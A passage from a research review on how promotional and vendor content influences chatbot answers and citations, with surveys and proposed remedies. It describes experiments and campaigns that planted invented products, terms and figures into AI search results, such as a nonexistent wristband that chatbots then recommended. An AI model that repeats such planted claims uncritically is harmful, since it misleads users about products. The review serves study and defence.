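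Where the text appeared also mattered. In a comparison on obscure travel destinations, single articles on sites that the services often cite showed up before matching articles elsewhere, and 40 posts on a self-hosted site produced no citation within a week. A company may therefore get more from an article contributed to an often-cited site than from its own blog. Some services kept citing the articles for at least four days after Liu and colleagues had deleted them. The team also paid a marketing firm $14 to promote another invented research topic. An hour after the firm delivered its posts, one service, Doubao, cited one and repeated its made-up terms.

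Other stunts have had similar results. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) mentions a researcher's fake deodorant brand that ChatGPT recommended over real products. PPC Land's *What Ahrefs fake brand experiment actually proved about AI search* describes an earlier test in which Ahrefs invented a maker of luxury paperweights and planted conflicting stories about it. Almost every chatbot used false details from other sites, even though the brand's official FAQ denied them. A critic in Search Engine Journal disputed Ahrefs's conclusions. Still, the result suggests that a seller does not always benefit when little is known about its product, because a competitor or a prankster can also supply the missing information.

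### Why thinly covered products are more exposed

Both field tests suggest that promotional text has the most influence on subjects about which little else has been written. Ahrefs' pages got a new conference into chatbots' answers but hardly changed how often chatbots named a well-known company. In the other test, an invented concept appeared in far more answers than a new contribution to an old debate did.

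Like the invented concept, the fictional keyboard had never been written about before, but only three services cited it. One plausible reason is that the questions were different. Liu and colleagues asked what the concept was and how it worked, which only their own articles could answer. For the keyboard, they asked which one would suit a certain user and whether to buy it, and many pages about real keyboards could help with that. If so, exposure depends on how much has been written that answers the question, as well as how much has been written about the name. Liu and colleagues do not single out a cause, because the topics differed in several ways.

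Language models' answers about new AI safety products are vulnerable to promotional text when the question is one like "What share of attacks does this guardrail stop?", because the only published answer is perhaps the vendor's own, on its site and in its press release. For "What is the best VPN?", models can draw on years of reviews, though many of those are promotional too. "Which guardrail should I use?" probably falls in between. Several vendors compete, but few independent results distinguish their products, and Tang and colleagues found that models were easiest to sway when the options were close.

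This is an inference, since neither field test involved a safety product. Liu and colleagues also counted answers that repeated a marker even if they expressed doubt about the claim or attributed it to a source, so the counts include answers that a user might read with caution. For example, a model that writes "the company says it stops 99% of attacks" repeats the figure without endorsing it.

When few pages cover a product, honest evidence about it should also have more influence. If a few posts can put an invented figure into chatbots' answers within days, one independent test of a guardrail, published on a site that chatbots often cite, might change their answers about it just as quickly.

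## Surveys of the sources that AI assistants cite

The experiments above show that a promotional page can influence an answer. Researchers measure how often such pages appear in ordinary answers by putting many questions to assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini and classifying the pages they cite. Marketing firms have run most of these surveys. These firms sell software that tracks a brand's appearances in AI answers or services for increasing them, so they gain if companies believe that citations matter and that money can buy more of them. That interest does not clearly favour reporting a high or a low share of citations to vendors' own sites, since a low share helps to sell media outreach and a high one helps to sell blog articles.

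### Counts from universities

Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same commercial questions every day for 90 days and collected 468,037 citations. For questions about home internet service in the United States, providers' websites received 64% of ChatGPT's citations, 17% of Gemini's and 7% of Perplexity's. Perplexity's figure comes from few answers, because 96% of its answers to these questions cited nothing. For questions about a niche type of business software with many small vendors, about half of each assistant's citations went to vendors' websites. The software result is probably the better guide to what assistants cite about guardrails, because many guardrails also come from little-known companies.

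Chen and Koudas used small models through the programming interface, and people who use the website may see different sources. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) sent 117 shoppers' questions about physical products to ChatGPT's website and its programming interface at almost the same moment. On average, the two shared only 12% of their cited domains. Manufacturers' sites appeared more often through the programming interface, and technology magazines more often on the website. The 64% may therefore be too high for people who use the website.

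*Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (Žatuchin, 2026) analysed citations in language models' answers to questions about companies. Žatuchin works at an Estonian university and at Rankfor.AI, which develops brand-tracking tools and supplied the data. In the main dataset, which covers 66 brands and 12 languages, 17.6% of about 131,500 citations went to websites associated with the brand being asked about. The share was 6% for Gemini, 16% for OpenAI's models and 21% for Perplexity. The overall share mostly reflects Perplexity, which supplied 69% of the citations; weighting the three equally lowers it to 14.4%. The remaining citations are not all independent, because competitors' websites count as outside sources. The antivirus company ESET's website was the sixth most cited in the dataset.

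These shares depend on how researchers prepare the data. Many of Gemini's links run through a Google redirect address that hides the publisher. When Žatuchin corrected for this, the number of Gemini's 23,032 citations that counted as company websites rose from 1 to 1,477. The first version of the paper, from June 2026, gave 14.3% as the share of sites that the brands owned. Žatuchin withdrew that figure in November because the list of brand names behind it was missing and nobody could reproduce the result.

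### Lists in which sellers recommend themselves

For *Do Self-Promotional “Best” Lists Boost ChatGPT Visibility?* (Allsopp, 2025), the search-marketing firm Ahrefs gave ChatGPT 750 prompts asking for the best software, physical products or marketing agencies, and classified 26,283 source URLs. Blog posts from any publisher listing the "best" of something made up 43.8% of the sources. In 34% of the software prompts, the sources included such a list from a company that ChatGPT recommended. The figure was 17% for agencies and 4% for physical products, whose makers seldom publish lists that name competitors.

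Peec, which sells analytics for AI search, looked only at software. Its report, *Self-promotional listicles analysis* (Wells, 2026), covers 232,000 citations that six assistants made to 13,000 lists between December 2025 and February 2026. About 11% of the citations went to lists in which the publisher recommended its own product. The rate was 3.6% for ChatGPT, 10.3% for Google's AI Mode and 10.4% for Perplexity, and it showed no clear trend over the 12 weeks. One example is a list in which the security company SentinelOne ranks itself first. The method matched website names with the products listed, so it would miss lists that a company published under another name. It also included lists in which the publisher recommended itself but did not rank itself first.

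The two results for ChatGPT, 34% and 3.6%, have different denominators. Allsopp's figure is a share of prompts. Each prompt produced about 35 sources (26,283 / 750), so if 34% of the answers each used one self-promotional list, those lists would be about 1% of all sources (0.34 / 35). Wells' figure appears to be a share of cited lists, because the team collected only the most-retrieved lists each week. If lists are 43.8% of ChatGPT's sources, as Allsopp found, then 3.6% of lists is about 1.6% of all sources, so the surveys roughly agree. The 34% figure matters more if a single list can decide a recommendation, because a third of the software answers were exposed to one. If each source contributes only a little to an answer, the lists had little influence.

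Allsopp also found that ChatGPT more often recommended brands that ranked near the top of the lists it used. This is a correlation, and a good or famous product would tend both to rank high on lists and to be recommended by a model that had never read them.

Many cited lists come from publishers with no apparent product to sell. Overthink Group (2026), a marketing agency for software companies, examined answers about 250 niche types of business software, including security products. Pages with "best", "top" or a similar word in the title received 70.8% of all citations. Sites that the agency had identified as spam, which publish thousands of machine-written lists, received 14.5% of citations in ChatGPT, 11.3% in Perplexity and below 0.5% in Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. One such site named Adobe Express the best "slideshow presentation software" but left it off its list of the best "slides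 presentation software". These lists have no evident commercial slant, but whatever they state about a security product must come from somewhere else, so they add no independent evidence.

### Why vendors' share is 14% in one survey and 51% in another

*AI Citation Source Analysis* (GrackerAI, 2026) covers about 4,800 citations from 1,200 answers to cybersecurity buyers' questions on six platforms, and reports that 14% of the citations were to vendors' own websites. GrackerAI sells generative engine optimisation to software companies. DerivateX, an agency in the same business, asked ChatGPT one buyer's question in each of 40 software categories and classified 188 sources. It announced in a press release that software vendors "writing about themselves" made up 51% of ChatGPT's sources (DerivateX, 2026).

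The small sample does not explain the gap. If the 188 sources were independent, the margin of error around 51% would be about 7 percentage points. Sources cited in the same answer are not independent, so the true margin is wider, but it is unlikely to reach 37 points.

Comparing only ChatGPT makes the gap larger, because GrackerAI's figure for ChatGPT is 7%. GrackerAI also put comparisons and lists in a separate category, and vendors write some of those, but counting all of them as vendor-written would raise ChatGPT's share only to 9%. Wikipedia received 48% of ChatGPT's citations, possibly because some answers relied on what the model had learned in training, whereas DerivateX had switched web search on. Leaving Wikipedia out raises the 9% to 17% (9 / 52), which still leaves a gap of 34 points.

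Most of the remainder probably comes from differences in who counts as a vendor. Suppose ChatGPT recommends antivirus program A and cites a buyer's guide by the maker of program B. The guide is a third-party source about A, but it is also vendor content. Another DerivateX press release, also on 40 software categories, shows how much this matters. DerivateX asked each question ten times, and ChatGPT cited the recommended tool's own website for only 11.6% of its recommendations. In one answer, a vendor's guide to its category was the source for five recommended brands.

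The effect is even larger in *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (Kumar, 2026), which uses 149,912 citations collected by the author's company, Ranqo, another seller of brand tracking. Only 2.9% of the citations went to the website of the brand that Ranqo was tracking, but 75.2% went to other companies' sites, for a total of about 78%. The same data can therefore support the claim that assistants almost never cite vendors or that they mostly cite them, depending on whether "vendor" means only the tracked brand or any company.

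A more recent cybersecurity survey suggests that the subject does not explain GrackerAI's low figure. Temso's *The Websites AI Trusts When Recommending Cybersecurity Brands (Q3 2026)* (2026) covers 116,550 citations from five assistants in 12 countries. Temso, which sells monitoring of AI answers, classed 59% of Gemini's citations and 38% of Microsoft Copilot's as commercial.

| Survey | Subject of the questions | What counted | Share of citations |
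|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar | Many industries | The tracked brand's own site | 2.9% |
| DerivateX, repeated questions | Business software | The recommended tool's own site | 11.6% (of recommendations) |
| GrackerAI | Cybersecurity | Vendors' own sites, with lists counted separately | 14% |
| Žatuchin | Named companies | Sites associated with the company | 17.6% |
| DerivateX, single questions | Business software | Vendors writing about themselves | 51% |
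| Temso | Cybersecurity | Commercial sites | 38% (Copilot) to 59% (Gemini) |
| Kumar | Many industries | Any company's site | 78% |

The share rises as the definition widens. GrackerAI's figure would fit this pattern if GrackerAI counted only the site of the brand under discussion, and its comment that the other 86% are "third-party sources about your brand" suggests it did. But GrackerAI does not explain how it classified competitors' sites, so nobody can calculate how much of the gap comes from the definition. Its report also puts Wikipedia's overall share at about 18% in one table and 28% in another. Counting only third-party sources in the second table would raise the 18% only to about 21%.

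Some sites are hard to classify under any definition. Zapier sells software that connects other programs, but it also publishes many lists of products in categories where it doesn't compete. Wells found that Zapier's pages made up about 8% of the addresses cited by some assistants and 1% of those cited by ChatGPT, so how a survey classifies Zapier can change its totals by several percentage points.

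*Study: AI-Optimised Reporting*, by the Austrian university USTP and an agency, classified more than 24,000 sources that GPT-4o and GPT-5 used to answer questions about companies' reporting. Companies' own content made up 85% of them. Relying on company content makes sense for a question about revenue, since the annual report is the natural source, but it would be a problem for a question about how many attacks a company's guardrail stops.

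The broad definitions are more useful for measuring commercial slant, because rival vendors all benefit from claims that a type of product works. The counts closest to safety products are Temso's, DerivateX's 51% and Chen and Koudas's for a niche software market, and they are mostly near half. However, Overthink Group found that vendors received less than a majority of citations in every assistant. Vendors made up about three-quarters of the 100 most-cited domains in Google's tools, but only about a quarter in ChatGPT and Perplexity.

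The other half also includes some sources that are not promotional. Between the first and second halves of Temso's survey period, AV-Comparatives, a laboratory that tests antivirus programs, rose from 86th to 12th among the domains that ChatGPT cited. Temso calls this change only suggestive because its coverage of models and countries varied over the period.

### Findings that change in the retelling

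Within a few months of a marketing firm publishing a survey, other marketing firms quote it, and some alter the result. *Self-Promotional Listicles in AI Search*, by Texta, which sells software for tracking brands in AI answers, has nearly the same title as Wells' article and the same number of citations, 232,000, but the opposite conclusion. Wells found no sign that assistants were filtering out self-promotional lists. Texta says such lists receive 65% fewer citations than neutral ones because models "systematically deprioritize" them. Texta calls the work "our analysis" and never mentions Peec. Its list of assistants includes Claude, which Peec did not cover.

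Texta's numbers do not make sense as a survey of citations. The page gives a "citation rate" for each of five types of list, from 8.3% to 34.8%, with sample sizes that add up to exactly 232,000. A citation rate is the share of pages that assistants cited, so in a sample made up only of citations, every type would have a rate of 100%. Lists on companies' own sites also make up 87,000 of the 232,000, or 37.5%, whereas Wells found self-promotion in about 11%.

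The matching subject, title and total suggest that Texta took the number from Peec and attached other results to it, though Texta may have data that it has not described. Either way, a chatbot that retrieved both pages would find two apparent surveys of the same size with contradictory results. Texta's page also gives exact percentages and sample sizes, which make a text look rigorous, and the experiments with impossible statistics suggest that a model might give it weight.

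Other retellings change the findings less. Outpace SEO's *Self-Promotion Listicles* credits Peec with finding that 11% of "all AI citations" come from self-promotional lists, although the total appears to include only citations of lists. The error is understandable, because Wells' own summary also omits this restriction. Truelogic's *Major Brands Engineer AI Chatbot Recommendations Through Self-Promotional Content* says that an Ahrefs analysis from late 2025 confirmed that self-promotional rankings "directly increased" brand mentions, but Allsopp had reported a correlation.

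### Whether the cited page changed the answer

In June 2026, The Atlantic's *Your Search Results Are Getting Sloptimized* reported that Shopify, which sells software for online shops, had published at least 60 ranked lists of such software on its blog, with Shopify first on every one. When the reporter asked ChatGPT for the best way to set up an online shop, it named Shopify first and cited Shopify's own rankings among its sources. According to Truelogic's summary of the article, the project-management company ClickUp has published nearly 300 such lists.

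The citation shows that ChatGPT retrieved Shopify's lists, but not that it would have answered differently without them. Shopify is one of the best-known companies in its field, so a model could name it from memory. In Ahrefs' field test, too, most new mentions of its established software appeared in answers that did not cite the promotional pages.

A case involving an invented product provides much better evidence. Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) describes how someone entered a nonexistent smart wristband into software for generative engine optimisation, which wrote several promotional articles and posted them online. Some AI platforms then included the wristband when users asked them to recommend smart health wristbands. Chinese media exposed the case on 15 March, World Consumer Rights Day. The wristband had no real reviews or customers, so the recommendations almost certainly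 resulted from the planted articles. The newspaper also describes a little-known liquor brand that appeared in several platforms' top-ten lists after small websites published a ranking that placed it above Moutai, China's most famous liquor. That case is less conclusive because the brand is real, so the platforms may have had other sources for it.

Firms that sell such services use a similar comparison to show customers that a campaign worked. One industry representative told the newspaper that they ask an AI platform about a type of product before and after the campaign, and count it as a success if the brand appears only afterwards. A real brand can appear only afterwards by chance. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that when they asked ChatGPT the same question twice, only about 18% of all the products in the two answers appeared in both. That figure is a lower bound, because different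 names for the same phone counted as different products, but a brand could still easily be missing one day and present the next.

A model can also recommend a brand without citing anything about it. Chen and Koudas found that in 46% of the cases where ChatGPT named a brand that the question had not mentioned, none of the pages it cited named that brand. Position Digital, a marketing agency, counted 552 mentions of brands in 278 ChatGPT answers and 375 citations of the brands' own sites. A mention and a citation of the same brand's site appeared together 185 times, so about two-thirds of the mentions had no matching citation and about half of the citations had no matching mention. The agency concludes that third-party pages must have produced the recommendations, but what the model learned in training would explain them equally well.

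Conversely, a page can affect an answer that does not cite it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used the programming interface to see every page that ChatGPT's search returned. On average, the search returned 37 pages and the answer cited three of them. Chen and Koudas found that, at the same position in ChatGPT's search results, lists had about half the odds of being cited that other pages had, comparisons had about a third, and brands' own pages had 1.7 times the odds. If a model takes a recommendation from a list and then links to the product's official page, a survey of citations will record the official page and miss the list.

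The order in which a model receives pages also affects which ones it cites. Chen and Koudas gave the model behind ChatGPT eight real sources for each of 100 questions and rotated their order. The model cited the same source in 60% of its answers when the source came first and in 43% when it came last. Surveys of citations therefore partly measure the order in which the search step passed the pages to the model.

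Citations are probably more informative about products that a model has learned little about. In the niche software market that Chen and Koudas studied, the odds that an answer named a vendor were about 40 times as high if it cited a third-party page that named the vendor. For the large internet providers, they were about four times as high. These are correlations, but they agree with the field tests of new and established names.

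None of these surveys recorded what the answers claimed about how well a product works. If an answer cited a vendor's site for the price of a guardrail and an independent test for the share of attacks the guardrail stops, a survey would count one vendor citation, the same as if the answer had cited the vendor for "blocks 99% of attacks". To study efficacy claims, researchers would have to find each one in the answers, check whether a cited page contains it and identify who wrote that page. They would then have to repeat the question with the page removed from the search results, as in the controlled tests, to see whether the claim disappears.

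## Filtering, source labels and other remedies

Developers can remove vendor content before training, mark where it came from, or teach the finished model to treat it with caution. Companies that run chatbots can also change which pages a search returns and how an answer presents them. Nobody appears to have tested any of these remedies on claims about how well safety products work, so most of the evidence comes from related problems such as propaganda and unreliable news sites.

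### What a quality filter measures

Most quality filters give each page a single score. In the usual method, as Idahl and colleagues describe it, developers train a small classifier to imitate a large model's ratings of educational value, then discard every page that scores below a threshold. Other developers train the classifier to tell good examples, such as Wikipedia articles and textbooks, from random web pages. An older method keeps text that a simple model trained on Wikipedia predicts well, so it also lets through fluent nonsense.

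A polished white paper can do well under all of these methods, because it reads much like a textbook chapter and none of the methods checks who measured its figures. A single score also lets strengths make up for faults. Suppose a classifier gives a white paper four points for clear explanation and takes off one for sales talk, and the threshold is two. The white paper passes with three points, the same score as a page that explains things slightly less clearly but contains no sales talk.

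A filter could rate commercial bias separately and keep only documents with high educational value and low bias, so clear writing would no longer make up for a sales pitch. It would still let through sober vendor white papers with low bias scores.

One-sided claims seem to have little effect on whether a page passes existing filters. When Graf and colleagues replaced the reader comments on web pages with planted ones, 5.5% of the pages passed, compared with 7.2% with the original comments. They did not consider the difference significant. A comment is only a small part of a page, though, so white papers that promote a product throughout might be filtered out more often.

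Rating every page for bias takes relatively little computing. Idahl and colleagues used 3,936 data-centre chips to label about 500 million pages in three and a half hours. At the speed they measured on newer chips, 10 billion pages would take about 103,000 chip-hours. For comparison, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026, *TildeOpen LLM*) used about 1.5 million hours on a different type of chip to train a mid-sized model for 34 European languages.

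Idahl and colleagues said the most important next step was to test whether their labels improve models. No such test appears to have been published, so the benefit is still unknown.

### Models trained on promotional text

In the closest experiment, *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) sorted English web pages by register, or kind of text. They trained a separate model with 1.7 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of each register, then averaged each model's accuracy over nine standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

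| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Instructions, descriptions and opinion combined | 47.5% |
| Unsorted mix of all registers | 45.7% |
| Descriptions of things or people | 45.2% |
| Opinion, including reviews | 44.7% |
| Instructions | 44.7% |
| News | 41.8% |
| Advertisements and commercial sites | 39.3% |
| Machine translations | 37.4% |
| Lyrics and poems | 35.8% |

The model trained only on promotional text did worse than random guessing on one set of difficult science questions. This does not show that promotional text harms a model that also learns from other text, because Myntti and colleagues never added it to a mix or removed it by itself. The model trained on the unsorted mix, which contained plenty of promotional text, did better than every model trained on a single main register. The best combination left out promotional text, but it also left out news, forums, lyrics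 and machine translations, and omitting any of these could explain the gain.

The tests also did not cover products, so a model could lose no accuracy on science questions and still repeat that a guardrail stops 99% of attacks. The result for opinion pieces is more useful here. Adding them to instructions and descriptions raised the average score from 46.6% to 47.5%, and they include reviews, which a filter for educational value mostly discards. A developer who wants fewer sales claims in the data could keep more reviews with no apparent loss of general ability. However, the opinion category also includes sermons, so the result may not hold for reviews alone.

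Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, question whether developers will need general filters. They trained models of several sizes on 670 million tokens of raw web text and on five filtered versions of it. With enough passes over the data, models with at least 330 million parameters predicted good text better after training on the raw version. Even documents with their words in random order eventually helped. They project that training on a web-sized corpus would take about 10^30 calculations before the raw version gave better results, about 2,000 times as many as the largest current training run they cite.

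If Mohri and colleagues are right, developers will have less and less reason to filter for quality, and more marketing will get into training data. They make an exception for false statements that look like good text, which they expect to do harm however large the model is, but they argue that the web contains few of them. In a check on four academic subjects, documents that supported the correct answer to a test question outnumbered those that contradicted it by at least 12 to 1.

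That ratio is much less reassuring for a new guardrail than for astronomy. In the earlier invented example, 15,000 pages carried the vendor's text and 200 reported independent tests. If the vendor's figure is wrong, the false statement appears more often than the true one, and more computing power would only help a model learn the false one.

### Removing text by publisher

Bergmanis and colleagues filtered text according to whose interests it served. They first blocked web addresses linked to Russian state propaganda, using the kind of list that Latvia's media regulator keeps. Similar material remained on other sites, so they sorted the Russian text into 200 clusters by vocabulary and deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This second step removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

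The case shows that such filtering is practical, but also that a list of addresses misses text that has spread to other sites, and much vendor content spreads this way. The second step was crude, since it must have removed honest writing about history along with the propaganda. The equivalent for safety products would be to delete every page about VPNs, which would leave a model without information about them. It is also unclear how well the filter worked, because the paper's benchmarks test grammar, reading comprehension and general knowledge, not whether the model repeats less propaganda.

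Web addresses can also mislead filters. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, tried to exclude machine-translated sites, which often mark their Yiddish edition with "yi" in the address. The Forward, a long-established Jewish newspaper, labels its Yiddish edition in a similar way, so the paper also counted each site's language editions. In samples of 50 sites, suspected machine-translated sites had 25 other editions on average, and genuine ones had fewer than one. Nearly all the inspected sites that failed both checks were gambling, gaming, adult or commercial content farms.

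A filter for vendor content would also need two signals, because vendors write the technical documentation that models need. Blocking an antivirus company's whole site could easily do more harm than good, because it would remove the company's manuals and its explanations of how malicious software works. The models that Prakash and colleagues graded already got menu directions wrong far more often than they overstated protection, and a model without the manuals would probably do worse.

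The web address could identify the site as a vendor's, and the bias rating could then separate the white paper from the manual. Manuals also contain some efficacy claims, which filtering by sentence would remove. Myntti and colleagues cite earlier work that used a language model to classify training documents line by line. A chatbot can also look up a current manual when a user asks about a menu, so it matters less whether the model learned the manual in training.

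Even a perfect filter cannot supply missing evidence. Removing all the vendor's text about the invented guardrail would leave 5,000 pages and raise the share that report independent tests from 1% to 4%, but there would still be only 200 such pages. For a product that nobody has tested, the best answer a model could give would be that it has no figure, and deleting pages does not train a model to give that answer.

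### Training with the source attached

A developer can tell the model where a page came from instead of removing it. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the address of the site, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of every page. The model learned to predict the page but not the address. For the last tenth of training they left the addresses out, because users' questions don't come with them. A model that skipped this step averaged 50.3% on ten tests given without addresses, compared with 55.7% for a model with ordinary training.

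A model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% when the final step was included, the same as an ordinary model trained on 50% more text. The method requires almost no extra work, because crawlers already record the addresses.

These scores measure general ability, and the gain may have little to do with trust. The average stayed at 56.7% when Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string of characters, though a random string still identifies a site, and the model could have learned which strings came with useful pages. Short descriptions of a page's topic, which contain no information about the publisher, worked almost as well (56.6%). Gao and colleagues conclude that the labels help mainly by grouping similar documents. On a test of common misconceptions, the labels raised the score from 35.2% to 38.5%, but ordinary training on more text reached 37.8%.

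A more artificial experiment shows how a label can affect what a model remembers. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people. One-eighth of the text was useful biographies, whose subjects each appeared 100 times. The rest was junk biographies of so many other people that the models could not learn them. The junk cut the amount that models stored from the useful biographies by a factor of up to 20. Adding a special symbol to the start of each useful biography reduced the loss to about a factor of two. With the symbol and 300 repetitions, there was no loss.

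The models were given no explanation of the symbol, so they had to learn during training which text was useful. Allen-Zhu and Li expect site addresses to have the same effect on real web pages. But the junk text in their experiment was impossible to learn and did not contradict the useful biographies. The models learned which text contained repeated facts, which is different from learning which sources are reliable. Vendors repeat their figures often and consistently, so a model that could recognise vendor pages might even learn more from them.

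Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) studied source reliability in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on statements linking the aliases to the people. Each statement began with one of two meaningless tags, one used for statements that always agreed with the other training examples and the other for statements that never did. They then trained the model on new statements, each with one of the two tags, without any examples to check them against. The model learned more from the statements with the previously reliable tag.

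This is the best evidence that a model can learn to discount a source, but the effect was small, and Slocum and colleagues saw no strong sign of it with more realistic documents. The model also absorbed some of the information introduced by the unreliable tag, probably because the names appeared together. The effect depended on word order and was noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters. On one type of question, the model learned more from text with a tag it had never seen than from text with the reliable tag, which the researchers could not explain.

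The effect also shrank as tags became less reliable guides to truth, and a vendor's web address is a weak guide. Most of what a VPN company publishes about its prices, apps and settings is true, so a model that learned each site's overall record might rate the company's site as highly reliable and extend that trust to its claims about how well its product works. The tag would need to include the kind of claim along with the web address, or at least the publisher's interest in the claim.

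Studies have not settled whether labels other than web addresses help. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that only addresses made training faster, while quality scores and broad topic or format labels made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that finer quality scores and finer domain labels helped, and that a model can also benefit from predicting the label after reading the page. Either design could easily include a label such as "written by the seller", but neither paper reports on one. *Beyond URLs* also leaves open whether labels help in the later stages of training.

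Source labels can also steer the finished model. When Gao and colleagues put the address of a trivia site in front of common-knowledge questions, accuracy rose from 54.7% to 60.9%. The address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, lowered it slightly, to 53.6%. A chatbot's operator could add the address of a testing laboratory when a user asks about an antivirus program, but the model might imitate the style of a laboratory report and make up the results.

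Models seem to pick up some information about reputations from ordinary training. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that models trained on images and text treat some news outlets as more credible than others, in a pattern that partly matches a professional service's ratings. The study covered only eight outlets, and training data contains far more about the reputations of newspapers than about those of companies that make guardrails.

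### Fine-tuning and instructions

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer could train a model on answers that handle vendors' efficacy claims well. One answer might say that the company reports blocking 99% of attacks in its own test and that no independent result is available. Another would confirm a vendor's figure that outside tests support, since a model trained only on corrections might learn to treat every vendor's claims as unreliable. No published study appears to have trained a model on such answers and then measured what it says about product efficacy. Ordinary fine-tuning did weaken the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues had planted, but the training examples were not designed for that purpose.

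Most of the work would be finding an independent figure for each product, and few such figures exist. It is also uncertain whether a model trained on answers about 50 products would answer correctly about a fifty-first or only memorise the answers it was trained on.

Telling a model to consider the source takes far fewer resources. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, first measured what 13 models do without such an instruction. They asked a question with a numerical answer, told the model that a news site gave a different figure, and asked again. The 132 sites varied in popularity and in reliability, as measured by combined published ratings. The figures attributed to the sites were the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three.

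A site's reliability had little effect on how much the models changed their answers. Between two sites, the models made the larger change for the more reliable one 51–52% of the time, when chance would give 50%. A site's popularity had about twice as much effect, though that was also small. Telling two of the models that the claim came from a web search made little difference.

Newer models were better at keeping a correct answer when given a false claim. GPT-5 did so in 92% of cases, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5, but reliability had hardly more influence on its answers. This improvement helps little when a model has no correct answer to begin with, as with a guardrail released last month.

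Ashkinaze and colleagues then instructed the models to rate each site's reliability before answering again. These ratings were moderately accurate, correlating at 0.41 with the published ones. The correlation between a site's published reliability and the size of the change rose to 0.09, from about 0.03 overall. Using the models' own ratings instead gave a correlation of 0.46. The models therefore misjudged some sites and also did not fully act on their own judgements.

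Another instruction was to weigh new evidence against prior beliefs in proportion to the source's reliability. Models given this instruction became more sensitive to reliability, but they also changed their answers too much and abandoned correct answers more often. Ashkinaze and colleagues have released about 280,000 further questions that developers could use for fine-tuning, which may work better than instructions.

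Other results for instructions are mixed:

- *ConflictScore* (2026) had a model judge how trustworthy the retrieved documents were before it rewrote its answers. Its score on a test of common misconceptions went from 85.03 to 85.19, which is practically no change.
- *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026) added an instruction to be sceptical when 12 models recommended products from polluted web pages. In some categories the pages then fooled the models more often, by 32 percentage points for phones and computers and 18 for makeup. The worst results came in categories where the models would otherwise have recommended a real product.
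- According to its title, *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that a user's prompt of about 30 tokens defeats sponsored recommendations in 12 models. That paper is about models with a cue to favour a sponsor. A table would help less if every figure in it came from a vendor's page.

The sceptical instruction may have backfired because it made models doubt the genuine products as well as the planted one. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* also examines a stricter defence, which keeps only brands the model would have named without reading any web page, and counts how many recommendations of real brands this would remove. For safety products, the defence would favour well-known brands and exclude a new guardrail even if it had excellent test results.

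Telling a model about a seller's interest is more specific than telling it to be sceptical in general. In experiments by Wu, Liu and colleagues, reminding models of an advertiser's motives helped them discount its claims. Developers could check such an instruction with a method from *The SMeL Test* (2025), which gives a model one untrustworthy document, labelled with its web address, and a question that the document answers. The model passes if it declines to copy the answer. If the document were a vendor's white paper, the model could also pass by attributing the answer to the vendor.

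### Ranking and labelling retrieved pages

A chatbot's search step could rank reliable pages higher before the language model reads anything. *TRACE* (2025) trained a small model to score text for reliability from 0.1 to 1.0. No publisher appeared in both the training and test data, so the model had to learn from the text instead of memorising reputations. It can therefore score a site that nobody has rated.

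The scoring model would probably also give a good white paper a high score. Its instructions give more credit to statements backed by transparent methods such as statistical data, and Pradhan and Goley's models accepted that kind of support even when the statistics were impossible. The scoring model also processes only the first 2,240 tokens of a text, perhaps 1,700 words. In a long white paper, the note that the vendor ran its own test may come after that.

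An operator could instead use a list of publishers, favouring testing laboratories, regulators and universities on questions about efficacy and still using vendors' sites for prices and settings. This is simple and easy to explain, but somebody has to maintain the list, and it would not reveal that a vendor had helped to edit a report. It also gives the operator a lot of influence over which companies do well, and an operator that sells its own guardrail would have a conflict of interest.

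A chatbot could leave the judgement to the user by labelling each link in its answer to show whether the publisher makes the product, makes a competing one or earns a commission on sales. Labelling only the maker's own site would miss most vendor content, since assistants in Kumar's survey cited other companies' sites far more often.

Users seem to want to know whether a cited source is promotional. In interviews for *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), people who used Microsoft's Copilot suspected that some cited sites had paid to appear, as advertisers do in search results. One did not know whether that was possible but said, "I wouldn't be surprised". Participants also tended to assume that the cited pages were the most relevant, even though some found the links they followed unhelpful or misleading. A source label could correct both impressions, since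 a vendor's page can be promotional even if no one paid for it to appear in the answer.

No published trial appears to have measured whether source labels change what users believe about a security product. Labels cannot help when a model repeats a claim from its training data, because there is no page to label.

### Spam policies and disclosure law

Search companies' spam rules affect chatbots indirectly, because a page that a search engine removes is harder for a chatbot to retrieve. In 2024 Google banned mass-producing low-value pages to manipulate rankings, as well as "site reputation abuse", in which a well-regarded site publishes someone else's content mainly to exploit the site's ranking. These rules can apply to machine-written product lists and some sponsored articles, but an original white paper on the vendor's own site breaks neither. Wells' survey also did not show assistants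 dropping self-promotional lists.

Google also asks publishers to mark paid links as "sponsored" in the page's code. A training filter could use this label, but the programs that extract a page's text usually discard the code around it.

Advertising law concentrates on hidden payments and false claims. The FTC's endorsement guides call for clear disclosure when a reviewer has a financial tie to the seller. A rule the agency adopted in August 2024 prohibits a company from presenting a review site it controls as independent. European Union law bans paid editorial content that does not make the payment clear. Compliance is incomplete, as the VPN videos with undisclosed commission links showed.

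Even when a trade site meets its obligations by labeling an article as sponsored, a chatbot can repeat the article's claim without the label. EU law also requires search services to disclose payments for a higher ranking, but this doesn't cover a vendor whose white paper shapes a chatbot's answer, because the vendor has paid the chatbot's operator nothing.

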